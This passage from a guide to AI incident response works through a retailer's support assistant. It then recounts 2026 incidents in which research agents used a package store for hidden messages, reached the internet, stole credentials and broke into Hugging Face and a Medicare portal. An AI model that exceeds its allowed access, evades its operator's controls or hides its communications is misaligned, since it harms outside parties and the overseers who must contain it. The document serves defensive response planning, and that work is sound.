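The filter would raise about 15 false alarms a day and catch a real attack about once a week. Staff who opened every alert would read 111 legitimate conversations for each attack they found, and would soon stop reading carefully. Even if the filter raised a tenth as many false alarms, only about 8% of its alerts would be real attacks.

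The total number of alerts is more informative than any single alert. On an ordinary weekend, the filter flags about 30 of 3,000 conversations. If 50 of the 3,000 are attacks, it also flags about 45 of those, so the total rises to about 75 and most of the alerts are correct. The retailer could set an alarm on the daily total and investigate individual alerts only when other evidence points to the same conversation. This won't help against an attacker whose emails the filter doesn't recognise.

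Signals from ordinary code produce fewer false alarms. The database may refuse a lookup because an honest customer mistyped an order number, but 30 refusals in an hour need an explanation. The retailer could also keep a fake customer record in the live database and treat any request for it as a warning, since nobody has an honest reason to ask for it. Nelson and colleagues recommend decoys of this kind, which they call deception technology.

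CoSAI has published sample playbooks in a format that software can read and partly carry out. Its playbook for prompt injection starts with a scan for known attack templates. If the scan finds something, the playbook suspends the session if the text came from a user, applies stricter checks or removes the content if it came from a retrieved document, and takes the agent offline if it came from the agent's own configuration. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends. The attacks on Copilot got past Microsoft's classifiers, so a retailer that relied on this playbook alone could close the case while the attack was still going on. A customer's complaint should open an investigation whatever the scan finds.

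### Preserving the evidence

Some containment measures destroy evidence. For assistants with memory, CoSAI suggests resetting the memory or purging the conversation history. Either step would delete a planted note and any sign of who planted it. CoSAI therefore wants responders to make copies first, including one of the vector database.

The retailer should copy the relevant logs, the saved notes, the index, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Someone should record a hash of each copy, where it is and who has opened it. The responders should also write down what they do and when, because their test queries may later look like part of the attack. Nelson and colleagues don't expect formal chain-of-custody procedures, the kind a court might ask for, in every incident. But on the first day the retailer won't know whether the case will end up with the police.

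Copying the memory shouldn't delay containment while money is still going out. Switching off the refund tool takes seconds and deletes nothing, so it can come first. Clearing the memory can wait until somebody has copied it.

CoSAI suggests using AI to summarise the evidence, but warns that an attacker may target the analysis tools too. In a prompt injection case, the evidence contains text that has already misled one model and could mislead another. The model that reads the logs should have no tools, network connection or passwords, and a person should check its conclusions against the original entries.

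### Choosing what to switch off

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. The retailer has roughly six options, each suited to a different kind of problem.

| Action | When it fits | What it costs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear memory | Someone has planted a saved note | The assistant forgets which pumps honest customers own | The same text in old tickets |
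| Quarantine documents | A manual or article is false | No answers from those documents | Wrong answers that customers already have |
| Disable one tool | Refunds or lookups are going wrong | Staff do that task by hand | Misuse of the other tools |
| Revoke credentials | Someone has stolen a password or token | Everything that uses it stops until staff replace it | Data the thief has already copied |
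| Return to an earlier version | Trouble began after a change to the prompt, model or a tool | Recent repairs disappear too | Any cause older than that version |
| Stop the service | Nobody knows the cause, and the harm could be serious | 1,500 customers a day wait for staff | The cause itself |

Nelson and colleagues suggest classifying measures by how long they are allowed to stay in place. An emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. Without such a limit, a tool that somebody switched off during an incident may stay off for months because nobody remembers why it was disabled.

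Responders can also let an attacker continue in a closed-off copy of the system to learn more. It is dangerous to delay shutting the attacker out, and responders should consult the legal department first. A retailer without a full-time security team should probably just shut the attacker out.

Someone must have the authority to decide what to shut down. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal department advises. A small retailer can combine these roles, but it should write down who may disable refunds at the weekend without waiting for advice.

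AI-IRS, the AI Safety Institute's concept for AI incident response, explains why organisations often stop more than they need to. Its two criteria are observability (how well staff can follow the basis of a system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows) and controllability (how well they can limit the effects of its behaviour). Here are the four combinations, with the altered manual as the example.

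| | Staff can isolate the faulty part | Staff can't isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see the cause** | The ideal: they quarantine one manual | Limited control: they know which manual is false but have no way to remove it |
| **Staff can't see the cause** | Limited observation: they could remove any manual but don't know which, so they stop too much | Unmanaged: wrong answers continue and nobody knows why |

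Suppose the altered manual affects 0.4% of conversations, or six of about 1,500 a day. If staff can identify the manual, they remove only that document. Otherwise they may stop the whole assistant, which would also delay about 1,494 customers a day whose questions had nothing to do with the manual. Over a three-day investigation, that would be nearly 4,500 people.

Stopping the service is sometimes the right choice. While the cause is unknown and another pump could burst, the retailer should stop giving pressure limits, although it can tell only afterwards how much of the stoppage was avoidable. If developers have built a switch that turns off only technical answers, refunds and order enquiries can continue.

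The institute illustrates its argument with an invented customer-support assistant. An attacker hides an instruction in a page of the assistant's FAQ, and the assistant starts telling everyone that returns are free. The warehouse fills up, nobody can find the cause, and the company suspends its use of AI. In a second version, monitoring detects the changed page and the assistant switches to a backup FAQ. The example illustrates the approach but isn't evidence that it works.

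The institute eventually wants an "AI as an Incident Judge" to infer the cause and choose the smallest sufficient containment. The judge would have to read the attacker's text, so it could be manipulated too. It would be safer for the judge to recommend an action from a fixed list and for ordinary code to allow only actions that are easy to reverse, such as quarantining a document.

A deployer that rents its model can't follow all of CoSAI's steps, which include keeping a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) as evidence and rolling the model back to a secure version. The retailer doesn't have the weights, so it can't copy them. It also can't examine the model's internal activations, remove a backdoor, search the provider's logs or check whether the provider has deleted leaked text. It can return to an earlier model only while the provider still offers it.

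The retailer can stop sending text to the provider, revoke its own key, switch to another model that it has already tested, and ask the provider to preserve its records. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and the machines it runs on. Deployers are responsible for prompts, filtering inside the application and detecting incidents, so the retailer shouldn't expect its provider to notice false refunds. CoSAI wants the contract to specify each side's duties in an incident. For a small company, the most useful clause may be one that gives a phone number the provider answers on weekends.

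### Removing the cause and restoring the service

Removing the cause starts with finding out how far the damage reached. Suppose staff quarantine the altered manual nine days after it entered the index, and the logs show that retrieval had fetched it in 0.4% of conversations. The number of conversations to review is

1,500 × 9 × 0.004 = 54

With a record of retrieved passages, the retailer could review only the affected conversations, which would take four and a half hours at five minutes each. Without that record, it would have to review all 13,500 conversations, which would take one person about seven months.

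Staff have to count conversations from the time the altered file entered the index. If the first complaint came on the eighth day and they counted from there, they would review about 12 conversations and miss 42. The log also has to record the version of each passage, because the manual had the same name before and after the change.

Some of the 54 customers will have asked about something other than pressure. Others may have received the false number, which would now be in their tickets and perhaps in the assistant's notes. The redesigned assistant shows customers only their own tickets, so the number can't spread far, but a customer who asks again might get it from an old reply. Staff therefore search the tickets and notes for the number. They also correct the source file and check everything else the same supplier sent. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who look only at the parts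 they know about may leave the incident running elsewhere.

Staff then retest the repaired assistant as they would after a red-team finding. If the attack used to work one time in ten, they need to see it fail 29 times in a row, because without the fix the chance of that would be less than 5%.

Backups need to be checked before anyone restores them. In this case, last week's backup of the index would restore the altered manual, which had been in the index for nine days. The retailer needs a copy at least ten days old, plus the legitimate changes made since then.

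CoSAI recommends restoring the service gradually, with extra monitoring and approval from management at the main steps. The retailer could use four stages.

1. Staff put questions to the assistant, and customers don't see its replies.
2. Customers get answers from manuals that somebody has checked.
3. Order lookups return.
4. Refunds return, with a daily limit of €1,000 for the first week. Staff handle the rest by hand.

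Before the pressure to reopen gets strong, the team should write down a condition for moving on from each stage and another for going back. The incident ends when the service meets criteria set in advance, and somebody then writes a report on what happened and what the responders did. CoSAI recommends a review within one or two weeks of the end. Nelson and colleagues would share urgent lessons at once, which makes sense if another team runs a similar assistant.

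### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies had to respond. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives times to the minute, so readers can see which parts of the response worked and which didn't.

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*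 (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity made the store unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI also blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. Most of this was good practice, but the exercises resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

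The weakest part of the response seems to have been judging how far the problem went. Responders had seen the message board eight days before they took the package store offline, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about it or what it meant. The company rebuilt a vulnerable store and kept running models trained while the message board was in use.

Hugging Face's security team contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and ended on 13 July, after the team cut network access. A person reading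 one action a minute would need almost 300 hours to review them all, which is a good reason to have a model help with the analysis.

The attackers went from a malicious file to stolen credentials and then to other machines. The security firm Elastic calls this path familiar and says its detection rules already look for such behaviour. But Elastic sells those rules, and matching them to an attack afterwards is easier than catching it in progress.

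OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents by matching credentials. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its response. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the host name of OpenAI's package store. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI could make the match because its staff had preserved the agents' files.

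The alert that led to this discovery came on 19 July, from a new round of attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of the machine that runs the package store |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the exercise they had been set |
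| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the exercises |

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that the people on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

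The rule suits a company with staff on call around the clock and alerts that are usually worth reading. If the retailer applied it to its filter's 15 false alarms a day, staff could spend seven and a half hours a day ruling them out. The retailer should apply the rule only to signals that are rarely wrong, such as a request for the invented customer's record.

Containment took ten more days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models that had done most of the damage. On 29 July, it shut down another version from that family, which it had overlooked. Agents had also left stolen key material in a readable part of the package store, and on 19 July a different model's agents found it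 and used it to make themselves administrators. Deleting accounts would not have prevented this, so OpenAI also had to replace the key.

OpenAI's plan of action suggests what had been missing. The company promises severity levels that trigger escalation, a clear statement of who may pause work or isolate a system, and a tool for stopping exercises across the whole company. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise finds large gaps in monitoring and governance. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company considers the case a failure of alignment as much as of security, since the models should not have attacked anyone. Both descriptions fit, but only better incident response would have helped once the agents were outside.

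OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down before they act. It claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim, and a single incident can't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise on ordinary days.

Outside checks of all this are limited. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, the repair of 5 July and the slow start on 19 July. The public account of those decisions therefore comes mainly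 from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing them.

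## Whom to notify, and when

An organisation often has to report an incident before it has finished investigating, and sometimes before it knows the cause. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, allows 72 hours. Other laws allow from 24 hours to 15 days, and their deadlines run from different moments. The retailer should work out in advance which laws apply to it.

### Five questions to answer in order

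1. Whose data or systems did the incident affect? They may belong to customers, employees, suppliers or an outsider whose server the assistant reached. These people may need a warning even where no law requires one.
2. Which supplier has to act? The model provider may need to preserve its records, or the payment company to revoke a token. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data on the retailer's behalf must also tell the retailer about its own breaches without undue delay.
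3. Which laws apply? This depends on the organisation's location, sector and size, and on whether it only uses a model or also develops one.
4. When did each clock start? Staff should write down when the first report arrived and when they confirmed it.
5. What else is worth sharing, and with whom?

The question of when the notification period starts causes the most trouble. Some periods start when the organisation becomes aware of an incident, others when it reasonably believes or determines that one has happened. If the period starts with a determination, a slow organisation gets more time because it can put off deciding.

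### Duties that can fall on a deployer

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | National data-protection authority; also the people concerned, if the risk to them is high | 72 hours from awareness; for the people concerned, without undue delay | In force |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, heavy losses or considerable damage to others | National incident response team or authority | Warning within 24 hours of awareness, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that | Applies through national laws |
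| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National market-surveillance authority; the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
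| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | Not yet in force |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high. The 72-hour deadline applies until such a change becomes law, so the retailer should check the current text when it writes its playbook.

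Under the AI Act, a company that builds an assistant on a rented model and runs it under its own name is the "provider" of that *system*, so the retailer can't assume that these duties fall only on the company that made the model. But the duties apply only to high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists employment, education, law enforcement and border control among the high-risk areas, but not customer support.

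The other way for an AI system to count as high-risk is to be a safety component of a regulated product. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines count an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. An assistant that answers emails is not really a component of the pump, even though its wrong pressure limit could cause that kind of harm. The same model would be more likely to count as a safety component if a manufacturer built it into a pump's controls.

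This summer's amendments postponed the classification rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products. Until then, the duty to report incidents in high-risk systems will cover very few systems. The amendments also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports. OpenAI's own assistant would fall under that rule, but a retailer that rents OpenAI's model would still report to a national authority.

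CISA sent its final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027 and cover most companies larger than small businesses in 16 sectors. The scope is uncertain because companies and members of Congress complained that the 2024 proposal was too broad. Only incidents that actually jeopardise a system or its information would have to be reported, so near misses would not, although the JCDC's definition of an AI security incident includes them.

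Some American companies already have other deadlines. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, defence contractors have 72 hours to report an incident, and listed companies have four business days after deciding that an incident is material.

### Duties on developers of the most capable models

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
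| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
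| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | The state, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These laws apply to very few companies. SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a retailer fine-tuning a small model on its tickets will not reach that threshold. Its short list of critical safety incidents includes deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The amended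 RAISE Act follows California's law fairly closely but has a shorter deadline. California's emergency office must also accept reports from the public, so a deployer can report something alarming even if it has no duty to.

The European trigger is broader, and developers may report when they are unsure whether they have to. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required the report OpenAI filed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

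US federal guidance for these developers is voluntary. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency recommended ten practices for incidents in which an agent evades its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among them.

### A leak of 54 customers' conversations

Suppose that at 09:30 on a Tuesday, a customer forwards a reply from the retailer's assistant that quotes a stranger's order and home address. Two days earlier, a developer changed the code that issues per-customer tokens, and the new version sometimes attaches the wrong one. By 14:00, staff have switched off order lookups. The logs show that the assistant sent parts of 54 customers' conversations to other people.

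The GDPR notification period started at 09:30. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, takes "aware" to mean reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and it allows a short investigation first. But in one of its examples, an outsider receives somebody else's data and sends the company proof, and the board considers the company aware at once. The retailer therefore has until 09:30 on Friday.

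The company could skip the report only if the leak were unlikely to put anyone at risk. That is hard to argue when strangers have people's addresses and some tickets contain passwords. The first report can be incomplete. It needs a contact person, the kinds of data, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the steps taken so far. If staff find on Thursday that the true number is 61, they send a correction. A company that misses the deadline without good reason risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

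The law requires the retailer to tell the customers themselves only if the risk to them is high, as it would be for anyone whose password leaked. I would tell all 54, because the retailer can't know which of them has a reason to hide an address, and the emails cost almost nothing. The retailer should also ask the people who received the wrong replies to delete them.

The other laws add no notification duties here. NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, which include machinery makers and online marketplaces but probably not a shop that only sells parts. The assistant isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. The retailer isn't part of American critical infrastructure and doesn't develop large models. So the retailer has to notify one authority and some or all of 54 customers.

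If the model provider had leaked the conversations, the retailer would still have to report, but its 72 hours would start when the provider told it. The contract should therefore give the provider a deadline in hours to notify the retailer, and the address of an inbox that somebody reads every day.

### The JCDC playbook

On 14 January 2025, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It describes how AI providers, developers and adopters can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and what CISA may do with that information. About 150 specialists helped shape it, partly through two exercises.

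The playbook lists information for an organisation to share that would help others recognise the same attack: what happened, how staff noticed it, which models and other systems it affected, the attacker's methods and technical traces, and what has been done about it. CISA can check and combine these reports, then warn other organisations. Following the playbook is voluntary, and sending information to the JCDC doesn't satisfy a legal duty to report elsewhere.

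The sender controls further sharing by marking the information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide.

| Marking | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
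| Clear | Anyone |

These markings are not legally binding, so a sender relies on the recipients to respect them. If the retailer had found a new kind of injected email, it might mark the attacker's wording amber and a general warning green. It wouldn't send the leaked conversations to the JCDC under any marking, because they don't help anyone recognise an attack.

CISA called the playbook a living document at its launch and promised regular updates. There appears to be no published revision, and no public account of a company using it in a real incident. Its definition has had some use, for example at NIST's workshop in May. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now plans to examine what information sharing and reporting AI incidents need, so the next guidance may come from NIST.

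### Reasons to share early, and reasons to hesitate

Sharing early can help protect other organizations from the same attack. A retailer that sees one odd email can't tell whether it came from a lone thief or is part of a campaign, but an agency with 30 similar reports can. After attacks on water systems in several US states, Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition, said that reports let the government spot large campaigns and warn others before attackers reach them (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

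Companies hesitate to notify others partly because they fear lawsuits. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects a company from liability for sharing threat information if it follows the act's rules, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat. The act doesn't protect the company from claims over the incident itself. It may also be little help with an accidental leak like the retailer's, because it covers security threats and the leak didn't involve one.

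The act has been an unreliable basis for planning. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, and the latest short extension runs to 11 December 2026. A bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend it to 2035, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes an impasse in the Senate. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants a long-term renewal to address his concerns about free speech. A company that shared information during a lapse couldn't count on the act's protection. European companies have a steadier rule, since NIS2 lets organisations outside its scope report voluntarily without taking on additional obligations.

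The second worry is that a report describes a weakness that still exists. This is a particular problem for prompt injection, which a deployer may be unable to fix. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that companies thinking of joining Gold Eagle, a new US government clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, need to consider liability and confidentiality.

This worry applies mostly to wide sharing. The owner of an affected system and any supplier that can fix the vulnerability need to be told immediately. Other companies can usually wait a few days for the technical details, until a fix exists, as long as someone sends them a general warning. If the attack is already spreading, withholding the details protects very little.

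### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been researching medical spending. When it couldn't get some information from the portal, it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November. The dates below are Australian, so the break-in is dated 19 June, although it was still 18 June in the United States.

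| Period | Length | Who knew about the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 September to 15 September | 5½ days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody looked at the message for about 35 hours. Staff then spent four days confirming that the flaw was real. They took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in on 19 September.

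A rule requiring notification within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by 26 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that its model had reached patient records, and the government rated the impact low. But for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a live government server and the server's owner did not. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. If Services Australia had kept its logs for 90 days, as the retailer does with its full conversations, it would have had one week left to read them when the email arrived.

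The usual reason for waiting is that early information can be wrong. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in late September, ministers said the agents' contact with three other Australian sites looked entirely normal. By the October hearing, the count was at least five government sites, with non-public data taken from some of them. Still, a preliminary notice would have let Services Australia close the portal in August, even if some details had to be corrected later.

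OpenAI later accepted this view. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company's response "was not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify the parties concerned immediately. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

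The government's messages show that it was worried about OpenAI publicising the breach on its own. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was about to publish. Services Australia's security chief planned to seek an agreement that neither party would announce the breach alone. By then the portal was offline, so an announcement would have been embarrassing but not very dangerous. A week earlier, an announcement could have pointed attackers to an open server. A private warning to the owner carries much less of that risk, so it shouldn't have to wait for an agreed public statement.

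Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome them. The details of the reporting rule matter, because the developer laws in California, New York and the EU would not necessarily have helped Services Australia. The break-in injured nobody, so it probably did not count as a critical safety incident under California's law. All three laws require the developer to report to a government office, but not to warn the owner of the system its model broke into.

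## How to design and run a tabletop exercise

Nobody at Services Australia was watching the mailbox that received OpenAI's warning. An organisation can find a gap like that in advance by holding a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which the people responsible for a response work through an invented incident without touching real systems. A facilitator describes the situation and asks the players what they would do. The facilitator then introduces a scenario event (practitioners call it an "inject"), a new piece of information that forces another decision.

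The basic method comes from NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (SP 800-84; Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006). NIST lists no later edition. The guide was written long before AI assistants could pay refunds, but most of it covers how to get the right people to discuss the right problem, and that hasn't changed much.

### From a decision to a list of gaps

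1. Choose a decision to test. Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, asks clients why they want one, as Hurley reports in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*. "To practise for AI incidents" is too vague an answer. A better one for the retailer is that it doesn't know whether its weekend staff would stop part of the assistant before anybody had found the cause.
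2. Write objectives that somebody can score. Nobody can fail at "understanding AI risk better". The duty manager can fail to decide within ten minutes whether refunds stay off. NIST wants the criteria ready before the exercise, so that the person taking notes knows what to record.
3. Pick players who could make the decision in real life. NIST would include everyone with duties under the plan, but would first run separate sessions for senior and operational staff, because they have different responsibilities. At a company as small as the retailer these may be the same five people, so one session is enough. CoSN (2025), an association for technology staff in American schools, would also invite lawyers, communications staff and, where relevant, suppliers.
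4. Build a plausible chain of events. Each event should follow from what came before and force a choice. NIST prefers a short scenario, because players who get a long one often spend their time picking it apart.
5. Decide what each player knows. In a real incident one person has seen the log, another remembers Friday's mailing, and neither realises that the other needs to know. Private cards can reproduce this. The facilitator also keeps some facts back for players who ask the right question.
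6. Run it. One person leads the discussion and another takes notes. NIST suggests two to four hours for senior staff and up to eight for operational staff. It seats people away from their teammates, and if players get a guide in advance, it should reach them about a week before.
7. Record the gaps. Straight after the discussion, the facilitator asks what went well, where people need training and which parts of the plan need changing. A written report follows. NIST adds only that someone "might" then assign tasks, which seems too weak. Every gap needs an owner and a date.

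Even a simple exercise takes about a month to prepare, by NIST's estimate, and a large one three months.

When an exercise involves AI components, the first events in step 4 should fit more than one cause. The federal practices of October 2026 for agents that evade their operators' controls make a distinction that players will find hard to apply. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an outsider gave the instruction. An agent causes a "control incident" only if it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules. Both kinds of action can produce the same log entry. If the facilitator opens with "an attacker has injected your assistant", the players never have to ask for the evidence that distinguishes them.

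A planners' handbook from CISA (2023) describes a tabletop as informal and "stress-free", and CoSN asks for a "no blame" approach that tests processes rather than individuals. People admit more when nobody is grading them. But a relaxed conversation can't show whether someone would act within five minutes, so at least one event in the exercise should have a time limit.

Exercise material can also leak and be mistaken for a real incident. On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a nonexistent attack because somebody had mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario outside the command's headquarters. Built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* uses the incident to warn that an AI assistant summarising an exercise report may omit the label that marks it as an exercise,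 and a second assistant may then treat the summary as fact. At the retailer, an invented complaint sent to the support address would become a real ticket. The facilitator should hand out events on paper and keep the script out of any folder that an office AI assistant searches.

### CISA's exercise of June 2024

CISA held the US government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. CISA's announcement names 13 companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, as well as the FBI, the National Security Agency and the departments of defence and justice. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* counts 15 companies and reports that cyber agencies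 from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. Neither Google nor Anthropic is among the named companies, though CISA's list ends with "other leading technology firms".

CISA initially withheld the scenario for its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* but now offers it for download on the series page. The scenario covers 64 fictional days in three modules and involves a poisoned email filter, a false model update and stolen queries.

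These problems are well chosen because each would look different to the people handling it. An attacker can poison a mail filter with wrongly labelled examples so that it lets malicious mail through. Staff would notice only that the filter had got worse, which a fault could also cause. Other customers of the same supplier may have installed the false update too, so the company has to think about whom to warn before it finishes its own repairs. Stolen queries, the text that users sent to a model, can contain other firms' contracts, so the victims may not know about the attack.

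Government players joined only in the third module, probably because of CISA's objectives. CISA wanted to examine how companies respond to an AI incident in several stages, and what information they and the government could usefully share. In a real incident, an agency may know nothing until a company decides to call. If the FBI had been in the discussion from the start, no company would have had to make that decision. The companies first had to work out for themselves whether they had an AI incident and agree on words for it. Clayton Romans of CISA told CyberScoop that the exercise was partly meant to establish a common vocabulary with companies new to this work.

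An agency may already have similar reports from other companies in the first week. Because the agency enters this exercise late, participants can't see what an early warning from it would have changed.

The scenario is weakest on speed. It covers 64 days in four hours, or one day every 3.75 minutes. At that pace, the 30 minutes that OpenAI's responders now have to rule out a false alarm would pass in under five seconds. Even if a facilitator skips the quiet days and slows down for the busy ones, players in a two-month plot mostly decide what the company should do next. When an agent can act, they mostly need to decide who will stop it immediately. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents were reading its stored secrets within three hours of the first alert. Few companies had given an agent that much power in June 2024, so the omission is understandable. Anyone who reuses the scenario today should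 add an event in which the AI component keeps acting while the players talk.

The plot also has many attackers, who poison, forge and steal, so players get little practice with a component that fails without being attacked. An exercise for more than 50 people from many organisations also can't test who inside one company is allowed to switch something off. Even if the three modules filled all four hours, each would last 80 minutes, which gives each person about a minute and a half to speak per module.

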